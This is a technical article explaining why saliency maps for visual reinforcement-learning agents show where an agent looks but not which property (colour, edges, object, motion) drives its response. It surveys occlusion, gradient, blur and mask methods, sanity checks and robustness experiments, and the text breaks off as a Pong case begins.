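# Object, colour or edges: finding which visual property drives an agent's response

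## What a saliency map shows when it highlights a car

A saliency map is a heat map over an image that scores how much each region affects a model's output. People use these maps to explain image classifiers, which label pictures, and visual agents, which choose actions based on images. Examples of visual agents include a program that plays a video game from the screen, a driving model that steers from camera frames, and a robot arm that uses a camera to find a cup.

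If the saliency map for a driving model highlights the car ahead, something in that part of the image affects the steering. The map doesn't show whether the model has recognised a car. It could look the same if the model responded to a dark patch against a pale road, or to the hard line along the car's roof. The difference may never affect the model's driving on the roads where it was trained. It shows after the model is deployed, when a white car pulls in ahead or fog softens the outline.

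### The agent, its response and the map

Many visual agents learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes how, at each step, the agent receives a state, chooses an action, moves to a new state and collects a reward, and how it learns over time to make the total reward large. For a visual agent, the state is an image or a short stack of images, and the policy is the function from image to action. Many agents also learn to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward they can expect if they take action a in state s and then follow their policy. Other agents, including many driving models, learn by copying recorded human behaviour, and their saliency maps are ambiguous in the same way.

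A pixel agent is a visual agent trained on whole frames, with no separate step that extracts objects and no input labelled "car". If the network contains a car detector, that detector came from training, which could instead have produced something simpler that worked just as often.

Every saliency map explains one particular output, called the response, such as the probability of an action, an estimated value or a steering command. In *TuringPAI* (2026), a paper on models that drive from several cameras, the response is a whole planned trajectory, and the maps cover seven camera views of two left turns, one by day and one by night. In the front view, one version of the model gave more weight than the other to a spot at the front left, where there was a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian or cyclist, say). *TuringPAI* cautiously attributes this difference to a possible extra visual cue. The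 map can support little more than that, since the cue might be a person, a bright jacket or an upright outline.

Saliency maps are much more common than tests that could show which visual property an agent responds to. In papers up to 2024, Saulières counted 32 works that explained an agent's choice of action with saliency maps. Five used counterfactual states, which are altered inputs on which the agent would have chosen differently. Most of the saliency experiments ran on Atari 2600 games, so much of the evidence about saliency maps for agents comes from small, blocky images.

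### Why the property matters

Here, a property is anything about a region that can change while the region stays in place, such as colour, edges, texture, shape, size or motion. Edges are the places where brightness or colour changes sharply, including an object's outline. It matters which property an agent uses because some properties are correlated with the right action only by accident. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that rely on a feature that is correlated with the best action but does not cause it. Such a feature is called spurious. A policy that relies on a spurious feature and fails when the correlation breaks is called a shortcut.

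*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) gives an example from Pong, the tennis-like Atari game. In normal play the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can do well by tracking the paddle. If the opponent behaves differently, that agent misses the ball, while an agent that uses the ball's position and velocity is unaffected.

A saliency map can expose a shortcut when the spurious feature occupies its own part of the screen. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) gives the clearest demonstration. In three games, the experimenters added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, whose intensities encoded an expert agent's most probable move. They trained one set of agents with these hints and a control set with random values in the same pixels, until all of them scored at or above human level. Nobody could tell the two sets apart by watching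 them play, but their saliency maps, made by blurring small regions of the frame, differed clearly.

The hints were at the top of the frame and the game was below, so knowing which region the agent used was enough to know which feature it used. A car's colour, however, is in the same region as the car. Suppose a driving model was trained only on footage from a depot where the vehicles ahead were white vans. A model that brakes for white patches would do well on this footage, because white patches appear when it needs to brake. Saliency maps would highlight the van both for this model and for one that brakes for vehicles.

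### Three readings of one highlight

When a saliency map highlights a car, the agent may be responding to the car as an object, to its colour, to its edges, or to something else. These explanations predict different responses when somebody changes the car.

| If the response depends on | Repaint the car, keeping its contrast with the road | Blur the car | Put a crate of the same colour in its place |
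|---|---|---|---|
| the car as an object | little change | little change while the car is still recognisable | large change |
| the car's colour | large change | little change | little change |
| the car's edges | little change | large change | depends on how well the crate's outline matches |

Repainting and blurring are property edits, which change one property of an object and leave the others unchanged as far as possible. But painting a dark car the same grey as the road removes its outline as well as its colour, which is why the table specifies the same contrast.

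The rows describe pure cases, and a real network may mix them. An agent that needs a red patch with a car's outline will lose its response under all three changes. It is also harder to show that an agent responds to the car as an object than to its colour or edges. The response would have to survive every change that leaves a car in the picture and disappear when something else replaces the car. Even if it survives many edits, it may still depend on a property that nobody changed, such as the car's size or the shadow under it.

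### What occlusion removes

The simplest way to make a saliency map is occlusion, which means replacing a region with background, grey or blur and measuring how the response changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this with an image classifier. The experimenters moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. They wanted to know whether the classifier located the object or relied on the surroundings, a question that occlusion suits well. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball in the same picture stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

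In another photograph, of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. This is a more precise location than "the car", but it still doesn't show which property the classifier responded to. A wheel is a dark disc with a round outline, and the grey square hid the darkness, the outline and the wheel together.

For agents, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, worked with whole objects. Their program finds the objects in a game frame by comparing patches with stored templates. It then paints each object over with the background colour and computes

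w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a),

where s is the original frame, s_o is the frame without the object, and a is the action the agent chose. A positive w marks a "good" object, one whose presence raises the expected reward. A negative w marks a "bad" one. They call the result an object saliency map, and in Ms. Pac-Man it is far easier to read than a scatter of bright pixels. The word "object" describes the mask, though. The program knows where the objects are and cuts along their outlines, and it would do so just as neatly for an agent that responded only to yellow.

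Painting a car over with road removes its colour, outline, texture, shape and size, as well as its presence in the scene. The difference w measures the joint effect of these losses, so a large w shows that at least one of the lost properties mattered, but not which.

### Eight pixels and three agents

An invented example small enough to check by hand makes this exact. The image is a strip of eight pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The background is 0.5 and the car is four pixels at 1.0:

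0.5, 0.5, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5

Three agents each turn the strip into a single number, the response.

- Agent A responds to colour, which here means brightness. It adds up the brightness above background and ignores anything darker. Four pixels at 0.5 above background give 2.
- Agent B responds to edges. It squares the difference between each pixel and the next, adds the squares and multiplies by four. The strip has two jumps of 0.5, each with a square of 0.25, so the response is 4 × 0.5 = 2.
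- Agent C is a crude object detector. It returns 2 if exactly four adjacent pixels differ from the background, whatever their brightness, and otherwise 0. Here it returns 2.

Occluding the car by setting its four pixels to 0.5 makes the strip uniform. It then has no brightness above background, no jumps and no block of four, so all three agents return 0. An object saliency map gives the car a score of 2 for every agent. Two property edits distinguish the agents.

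| Strip | Agent A (colour) | Agent B (edges) | Agent C (object) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original car | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Car occluded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car turned dark (0.0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Car narrowed to two pixels | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Darkening the car from 1.0 to 0.0 removes the colour agent's response but doesn't change the edge and object agents' responses, because the car contrasts with the background as much as before. Narrowing the car halves the colour agent's response, leaves both edges in place, and breaks the block of four that the object agent detects. The three agents respond differently to the narrow car, but this identifies an agent only if its formula is already known. If an unknown agent's response halves, it could be a colour agent with less colour to add up or an object detector that is less sure of narrow cars. Darkening the car distinguishes the two, because only the colour agent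 stops responding.

The edits need care even on eight pixels. If the tester had repainted the car to 0.75 instead of 0.0, agent A would return 1 and agent B only 0.5, because the repaint halves the height of each jump and B squares it. The edge agent would then look more sensitive to colour than the colour agent. If the tester blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, A stays at 2 and B falls to about 0.67, as predicted in the table of readings. But the blur has the side effect of spreading the car over six pixels, and C drops to 0.

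We could try to resolve this with a finer map, occluding one pixel at a time to see which parts of the car matter. The absolute changes for the four car pixels, from left to right, are:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (colour) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent B (edges) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent C (object) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Software usually scales a saliency map so that its largest value gets the brightest colour. After scaling, the maps for A and C are identical, with the whole car evenly highlighted. A reader therefore can't tell the colour agent from the object agent by looking at the maps, even though the two would fail under quite different conditions.

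Agent B's map looks different, but it is misleading. The agent computes only edges, yet its map is dark at both ends of the car, where the edges are, and bright in the middle, where there are none. Replacing the first pixel with background shortens the car but leaves it with two edges, so the response stays at 2. Replacing the second pixel makes a hole with two edges of its own, so the response rises to 4. The map therefore mostly shows the effect of edges that the occlusion created. The sign is also odd, because under the formula of Iyer and colleagues each middle pixel scores −2 and would count as "bad", although the car as a whole scores +2.

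A saliency map that neatly traces outlines does not prove that an agent uses edges. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found that the output of some saliency methods looks very similar to that of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

### Where, not what

Researchers have often pointed out, mostly about image classifiers, that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not tell the user what the network does with it. Rudin (2018) makes this point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* with two saliency maps of the same photograph of a dog. One map highlights the evidence that the photograph shows a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it shows a transverse flute, yet the two maps look essentially the same.

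*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) summarises the problem by saying that heat maps show "where" but not "what". Its example is a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard classifier labelled "shovel". The heat map marks a region but does not explain the mistake. The paper's own method, which looks for recurring patterns in the network's internal activity, suggested that the label came from dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people wear to clear snow from a driveway. "Dirt" and "ski pants" are human names for groups of similar image patches, so this too is an interpretation, but unlike the heat map it addresses what the network responded to. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) restates the problem and calls it more fundamental than doubts about whether particular heat maps are reliable. Concept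 relevance propagation and the method in *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) are other attempts to recover the "what" from inside the network.

Colour is especially easy to overlook in a saliency map. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) notes that maps do not usually highlight colour and contrast directly, because these are general attributes of an image that cannot be tied to individual pixels. This is clearly true of the tint of a whole scene. The colour of one car does have a location, so a map can highlight it, but the map would highlight the car's edges in the same way.

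For agents, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) come closest to stating the three readings in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They observe that many human concepts can map to the same set of pixels, so a change in the network's output after a change in those pixels does not identify the concept responsible. They add that grey masks and blurred patches produce frames the game could never draw, and that a network's response to such frames may be a poor guide to its behaviour in play. Agent B's response to a hole in the middle of a car is a small example of this second problem.

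### Greyscale and stacked frames

Before testing for colour, it is worth checking whether the agent receives any. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) set a pattern that many later agents have followed. The raw Atari screen is 210 by 160 pixels with a palette of 128 colours. To save computation, the researchers converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels. Greyscale is still in use: *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) converts its Atari frames with the standard formula

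Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,

where R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue and Y is the resulting brightness.

For such an agent, "colour" means brightness, as it does on the eight-pixel strip. With each channel running from 0 to 1, a pure red car has a brightness of 0.299. So does a green car at about half strength, because 0.587 × 0.51 is also 0.299. Repainting the car from that red to that green is obvious to a human player but doesn't change the agent's input. Repainting it from red to full-strength green nearly doubles its brightness and, on a dark road, also raises its contrast. A tester who chooses paints by eye can therefore miss a dependence on brightness or change the edges by accident. The tester can check for this by converting both versions to grey and comparing the values. Driving and robot models usually take colour images, so they may respond to hue.

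The same agents receive several frames at once, usually four. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a single frame may not reveal how fast or in which direction something is moving, but the network can infer this from a few recent frames. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, the agent repeats each action for four frames of a game that runs at 60 frames a second, so the oldest and newest images in its stack are about a fifth of a second apart. A car crossing the screen appears in a slightly different place in each of the four images.

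Motion is therefore a fourth candidate. Crossing a road depends on where the cars will be, and playing Pong well depends on the ball's velocity. Occlusion can't isolate motion either. Covering the car in all four frames removes its motion along with its brightness and edges. Covering it only in the newest frame makes it seem to move and then vanish, which is itself an unusual input. On the eight-pixel strip, a fourth agent that returned 2 whenever a block had shifted by one pixel since the previous frame would also fall to 0 under full occlusion, like A, B and C. Copying the newest frame into all four places in the stack does isolate motion. It keeps the car's brightness and outline as they were in that frame and removes its speed, although it also stops everything else on the screen.

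## How saliency maps are computed and how to check them

Besides occlusion, researchers have used gradients, local blurring, and masks learned by a second network to make saliency maps for visual agents. Each method disturbs a different combination of visual properties, and some add artifacts to the map.

### The gradient map

For a response y and an image x, the gradient map gives each input value x_i the score

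S_i = ∂y/∂x_i,

which is the rate at which y changes when x_i changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. Software computes all the scores in one pass by working backwards through the network from the output. When the response is a list of outputs, such as a score for every action, the full table of derivatives is the Jacobian, so papers on agents often call this Jacobian saliency.

The gradient map removes nothing from the image, but it doesn't isolate a property either. Slightly brightening one pixel on a car's roofline changes both the car's colour and its contrast with the sky. The derivative also describes only tiny changes. When a network's output is saturated, the derivative can be near zero even on the car that produced that output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* notes that the direction of the gradient need not match any change that makes visual sense, and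 describes Jacobian maps of agents as generally poor. These maps can still differ usefully from occlusion maps. For the edge agent on the eight-pixel strip, the gradient is large on both sides of each edge and zero inside the car.

A colour image has three values per pixel and so three derivatives, but a heat map shows only one number per pixel. Suppose one agent's response at some pixel is R − G, which measures how much redder than green the pixel is, and another agent's is R + G, a rough measure of brightness. The derivatives for red, green and blue are (1, −1, 0) for the first agent and (1, 1, 0) for the second. If the software adds them up, the first agent scores 0 and its map is blank there, even though the pixel affects its response. If the software adds up their absolute values, both agents score 2, and their maps no longer show the difference between hue and brightness that the separate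 derivatives did.

Stacked frames have the same problem. If an agent responds to the newest frame minus the oldest, the derivatives with respect to those two frames are 1 and −1, whereas they are both 1 if it responds to the sum. Adding the absolute values gives 2 in either case, so an agent that responds to change looks like one that responds to brightness. If colour or motion might drive the response, it is therefore better to look at the channels and frames separately before adding them.

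Some gradient methods also produce coarse maps. Grad-CAM weights each feature map of a late convolutional layer by its average derivative, adds the results and keeps the positive part, so its map has only as many cells as that layer. The agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* take an 80-by-80 frame and halve its width and height in each of four layers. A Grad-CAM map of the last layer would have 5 by 5 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, so a car, its outline and its shadow could fall in the same cell.

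### The blur map

The experimenters behind *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* replaced the derivative with a visible change. They blurred the frame around one point (i, j):

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M.

Here I is the frame, A is a copy under a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, M is a soft round mask around the point with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. They blurred only the newest frame and left the earlier ones alone. The score of the point is

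S = ½ ‖π_u(original) − π_u(blurred)‖²,

where π_u is the list of raw action scores before the network turns them into probabilities. A second map does the same for the estimated value. The experimenters repeated this at every fifth pixel, which takes 256 runs for one frame, and enlarged the result to full size.

Blurring disturbs sharp edges, fine texture and exact position together. Its effect on colour depends on the object's size. Under a blur of this width, a single bright pixel keeps less than 2% of its contrast with the background, while the middle of a square 20 pixels wide keeps over 99%. A sharp edge along the side of a large object becomes a ramp whose steepest step is about 13% of the original jump. The blur therefore nearly deletes a small ball but leaves a large car with its colour and a soft outline, so the two objects' scores measure different things even in the same map.

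The grid and the soft mask are also too coarse to separate the edge of a ten-pixel car from its body. And because the formula combines changes in all the action scores, a region can be highlighted because it affects the score for "fire" when the reader wants to know why the agent went left.

### Object masks and learned masks

Iyer and colleagues compute an object saliency map without a grid. They paint over one detected object at a time in the background colour, which removes all of its properties together. If the tester instead fills the object's outline with a grey that differs from the background, a grey silhouette stays on the screen. This removes only the object's colour and inner detail and keeps its outline, size and motion, so the test is close to repainting the object, even though the saliency formula is the same.

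Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, presented in 2025, train a second network to draw the mask. Their system, VisionMask, produces one map per action. For a frame s and a map m with values between 0 and 1, it builds

s′ = s ⊙ m + r ⊙ (1 − m),

where r is a fill. Training leaves the agent itself unchanged and pushes the mask in three directions: the kept part should lead the agent to the chosen action, the discarded part should leave it with no preference among actions, and the kept area should be small.

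In the racing game Enduro, the agent chose the same action from the masked frame as from the full one in 98.7% of cases with VisionMask, against 27.4% with the blur map. In Super Mario Bros., the figures were 95.9% and 16.9%. Part of the gap exists because VisionMask, unlike the blur map, is trained to produce this match.

The mask applies one value to all of a pixel's colour channels, so it can't keep a car's redness and discard its outline. In one Enduro frame, VisionMask highlighted the car ahead, and when Zuo and colleagues removed that car, the agent accelerated instead of moving left. This confirms that the region mattered, but not whether the agent responded to the car's colour, its edges or its identity as a car. The boundary between kept pixels and fill is also an edge, and a network that learns to draw masks could in principle draw a shape that triggers the action by itself.

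### What the fill does

Occlusion, blur maps, object masks and learned masks all need something to put where the object was. For a large, evenly coloured car on a plain road, the common fills have these effects:

| Fill | Car's colour | Car's outline | What the fill adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | removed | removed | nothing |
| Grey square over the car | removed | removed | the outline of the square |
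| Grey, cut to the car's shape | replaced | kept, at a new contrast | a grey car |
| Blur | mostly kept | weakened | a soft halo |
| Average of many frames | removed | removed, if cars appear in varying places | faint traces of the usual scene |

An agent can mistake a blurred patch for something real, even though blur seems like the mildest way to alter an image. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues found that some of their robot-arm agents confused the blurred patch with the target they had to reach. The researchers switched to patches from an average frame, which show roughly what the agent would normally see there.

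Huber, Limmer and André (2022) ran the largest comparison of fills on agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They tested five methods on agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 frames per game, after trying 4,918 combinations of settings. One of their measures was an insertion test, which starts with a fully covered frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with the pixels that have the highest saliency scores. If those pixels are the ones that matter to the agent, its output for the chosen action rises early, and the area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered is large. The fill was either black, which matches the background in most of these games, or random noise.

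These are the average areas for occlusion maps, with the Q-value as the response:

| Map | Ms. Pac-Man, black cover | Ms. Pac-Man, noise cover | Frostbite, black cover | Frostbite, noise cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black occlusion | 3.08 | 0.54 | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Grey occlusion | 0.32 | 2.98 | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| Random scores | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Each map does well with one fill and no better than random scores with the other. The results vary a lot from frame to frame, and Breakout follows the pattern less closely, but the reversal in these two games is too large to ignore. On a black screen, a black fill removes objects, while a grey fill also adds grey blocks to empty space. Huber and colleagues conclude that no single map shows which region mattered most in general, and that each fill tests a narrower question. VisionMask is also sensitive to the fill. In Super Mario Bros.,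 its insertion score was 67.5% with a background fill and between 51.7% and 56.9% with black, average colour or blur.

This dependence might help to identify the property, though it is a problem for anyone who wants one correct map. A tester can keep the frame, the region and the response fixed and change only the fill. If deleting a large car changes the steering and blurring it doesn't, the steering probably doesn't depend on a sharp outline. Colour, size and rough shape remain possible. If a grey cut-out in the car's exact shape also changes the steering, colour becomes the most likely property, because the cut-out keeps the outline. If blur has a large effect and the grey cut-out has little, edges become more likely.

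Comparing fills gives only a first hint. Neither Huber and colleagues nor Zuo and colleagues compared fills for this purpose; they wanted maps that match the agent's behaviour. The reasoning also fails for small objects, because blur almost erases them, and for a grey fill close to the object's brightness, because it hardly changes a greyscale input. A large response to a fill may also only mean that the agent has never seen anything like it. The comparison is still easy enough to run first, to help choose which property edit to try.

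### Edges that come from the method

Several methods trace outlines even when the agent doesn't use edges.

Saliency maps can resemble the input image partly because some methods multiply by it. Gradient-times-input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the derivatives along a path from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images. Black pixels therefore score zero under gradient-times-input, and under integrated gradients with a black baseline. On a black game screen, the map will therefore follow the silhouettes of the objects whatever the agent has learned. A black car would score zero even if the agent depended on it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* confirms that the structure of the image dominates such maps, especially when most of the image is empty.

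The structure of a convolutional network can also produce outlines in a saliency map. The network applies the same small filters everywhere, so every position in a flat area contributes the same derivative. The derivatives change where different units switch on, which happens mostly at edges. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that even a one-layer network gives maps that mainly capture edges. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, was among the methods whose output most resembled an edge detector's.

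Before running the agent, LIME divides the frame into patches of similar colour, called superpixels. It then deletes different combinations of them and fits a simple model to the agent's outputs to score each superpixel. Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same score, so the borders in the map are colour borders that the segmentation software found in the frame, regardless of how the agent responds.

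### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposed two tests in 2018 to detect maps that don't depend on what the model has learned. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In the first test, the experimenters replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map with the original at each stage. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

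Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed as the weights became random. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input had mixed results. A bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, which can't be seen from the brightness of the map alone.

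Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a method may fail the sanity check because of the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it, and could both be correct. They built tasks that required the network to ignore something. In one, each picture paired an object from a relevant group with an object from an irrelevant group, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the relevant object. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so it passed the check, as plain gradients did. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but argue that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

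Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. The first is in the measurement. A common index of similarity between maps A and B, called SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Pure noise has a covariance near zero with any other map, so the index is close to zero and the noise passes with an excellent score. A noisy method can pass for the same reason.

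The second problem is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part and g the upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no g can make the network respond to it, so an accurate map should leave that pixel dark both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of a classifier, lake water and grass stayed irrelevant, as this argument predicts. In networks with connections that skip layers, even the class scores stayed correlated with the originals. Guided backpropagation, which does badly on the randomisation test, beat the plain gradient in their occlusion-based tests.

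The replies give reasons to be less confident in both passes and failures on the test. A map can fail because the task leaves little else to highlight, or pass because it is noisy. The first problem probably applies to many games, since a Pong frame, like a handwritten digit, is a few bright shapes on a dark background.

The test can still find a specific fault. When Huber and colleagues applied it to their Atari agents, the blur map depended little on the weights of the output layer, which decide between actions. Using black instead of blur barely increased this dependence. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, increased it greatly, so the fault was in how the response was scored rather than in the fill. LIME did badly on one measure, which compares edges, probably because its superpixel borders stay in place whatever the weights are.

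A Q-value combines the estimated value of the situation with the agent's preference for an action. Huber and colleagues also isolated that preference by subtracting the average Q-value over all actions. In Ms. Pac-Man, most methods often highlighted the score display, which helps to predict future reward but isn't needed to choose a move. SARFA, which measures effects specific to the chosen action, didn't highlight it in any of the maps they looked at. But when they covered parts of the image with noise and measured the agent's preference, random maps beat every method in two of the four games in the main comparison.

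### A robot arm and a red cube

Dai and colleagues compared saliency directly with performance. They trained agents to reach a red sphere with a simulated robot arm, using a colour camera. Some agents also received readings from the arm's joints. Some trained with domain randomisation, in which the simulator kept changing the colours and textures of everything except the target. The researchers then added a second object to the scene, either a red cube as wide as the target or a yellow or blue sphere of the same size.

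These are the success rates for one arm, the Jaco, trained without randomisation:

| Agent's input | No extra object | Red cube | Yellow sphere | Blue sphere | Saliency on the cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.995 | 0.274 | 0.281 | 0.720 | large |
| Camera and joint readings | 0.995 | 0.258 | 0.451 | 0.914 | minimal |

The cube severely reduced both agents' performance, by about the same amount, but someone reading the saliency maps would have expected a problem with only one of them. The comparison isn't exact, because the maps come from the best of several trained copies, while the success rates are averages over all the copies. But when Dai and colleagues tested only the best copies, with the cube in nine different positions, the success rates were still close, at 0.18 and 0.20.

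They report a similar mismatch for another arm, the Fetch, trained with randomisation. The agent with saliency on the cube scored 0.963, slightly better than the agent without it, which scored 0.913. The best copies scored 0.49 and 0.50, so this case is much weaker than the Jaco one.

A possible explanation is that the map scores the output at one moment, while the arm has up to 20 steps to reach the target and the network carries a memory between frames. A small push towards the cube at each step could add up to a miss. A faint score can also be misleading: one Jaco agent had barely visible saliency around its own arm, but its success rate fell from 0.650 to 0.007 when the experimenters made the arm invisible. (The sight of a missing arm is unfamiliar in itself, which may account for some of the fall.)

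The extra objects revealed more about which property the agents used than the saliency maps did. The Jaco agents did worst with the red cube and the yellow sphere. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, while the blue sphere had no red in it, and Dai and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly detecting large red areas. An agent with randomisation and joint readings had a success rate of 0.970 with the cube present, so it had learned to distinguish the two red shapes.

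### Attention profiles

A single saliency map is weak evidence for a claim about an agent, but averages over many maps can be more useful. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the saliency within each labelled object and track the totals through training. They call the result an attention profile, though it measures relevance to the network's output, not human attention.

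Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the output and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions. For an object o, the profile is

h(o) = average over frames of Σ_k R_k · Σ_{p in o} R_p^(k),

where R_k is the relevance of unit k in the last hidden layer and R_p^(k) is the relevance of pixel p to that unit. They use the same 50 frames throughout, so when a profile changes during training, the cause is the network's weights and not the images. An outline that the method draws around every bright object can't explain such a change.

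Beylier and colleagues compared four learning algorithms in Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, using ten agents for each algorithm. Early in training, relevance shifted from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle for all four. By the end, the bricks had about 60% of the relevance for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn from a store of past experience, and about 20% for A2C and PPO, which learn from fresh experience. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward at points during training, while the A2C and PPO agents were hardly affected. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall made no measurable difference to any of the agents. QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so the scores alone did not reveal its sensitivity to brick colour.

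The profile showed the region, and recolouring the bricks tested one of its visual properties. Because these agents see greyscale frames, the recolouring changed the bricks' brightness and also their contrast with the background. The result rules out the possibility that the agents respond to bricks regardless of appearance, but it doesn't show whether they respond to brightness or to edges.

Another control they took as evidence against reliance on simple visual cues is weak. They swapped the colours of the two balls in a version of Pong and found the same preferences. But the colours were light grey, with a greyscale value of 236, and yellow, which converts to about 226, so the agents could hardly have seen the swap. The researchers also trained new agents on the swapped colours, and these could have learned a different cue.

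Other saliency methods gave broadly similar results, but the amounts differed. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the frame) and the blur map all showed that DQN and QR-DQN depended strongly on the bricks. All three also put over 60% of the relevance in the custom Pong games on the background, far more than layer-wise relevance propagation did, and SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight for A2C and PPO. An object's size also affects its relevance. A ball of twice the normal size received much more relevance before the agent had learned anything, so comparing the same object across agents or over time is safer than comparing a large object with a small one.

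### Checks before interpreting a map

The following checks take little effort compared with the problems a wrong explanation can cause. They test whether a saliency map correctly identifies the region that drives the agent's response, which has to be settled before asking which property of that region is responsible.

1. State the response exactly: the preference for one action, the scores of all actions together, or the estimated value. Keep the signs, colour channels and frames separate until you have looked at them.
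2. Apply the fill to empty background. If the response changes there, the agent is responding to the fill, and scores elsewhere will contain the same effect.
3. Make two dummy maps of the same frames, one with an edge detector and one with random scores. The real map should differ clearly from the first and beat the second in an insertion test, under more than one cover.
4. Randomise the output layer, then the whole network. Confirm that the agent's outputs really changed before you expect the map to change, and compare the maps with and without signs.
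5. Try the method on an agent for which you know the answer. Hint pixels like those in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* provide one, and a method that can't find a planted cue is unlikely to find an accidental one.
6. Repeat the map over many frames, with a second fill and a second method, and on several trained copies of the agent if they exist. Drop any claim that appears in only one version.
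7. Change the highlighted region in the running game or simulator, and change an unhighlighted region of similar size as a control. Measure success over whole episodes, because the Jaco agents show that a dark patch on a map can still make an arm miss its target.

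## What people conclude from saliency maps and where trust goes wrong

A saliency map that passes these checks identifies a region that affects the agent's response. People who look at the map usually also want to know whether they can rely on the agent in situations they haven't watched. To judge this from the region, they have to guess which of its properties the agent uses, and it is easy to guess the one a person would use.

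### Equal scores, different failures

A good score doesn't make that guess more reliable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on standard Atari games and tested them on altered versions without further training. Each row below compares two agents that were about equally good at the original game. Agents are named by their learning algorithm, and each score is an average over the middle half of the episodes.

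| Game | Change | One agent | Another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing Derby | fish on different sides | DQN: 32 → −90 | i-DQN: 32 → 20 |
| Breakout | all bricks red | i-DQN: 259 → 103 | M-DQN: 284 → 261 |
| Boxing | boxers switch positions | PPO: 99 → 57 | IMPALA: 94 → 94 |

Turning the bricks red lowered one Breakout agent's score by 60% and the other's by 8%, and their original scores gave no sign of this difference.

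Saliency maps might not have helped either. The colour agent and the object agent on the eight-pixel strip had identical scaled maps, and two driving models could also have identical maps on every recorded road. One might still miss a car in an unusual colour, or brake for a crate in a familiar colour.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The best-documented case of a saliency map misleading people about an agent comes from Pong, a game in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The first player to reach 21 points wins. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21.

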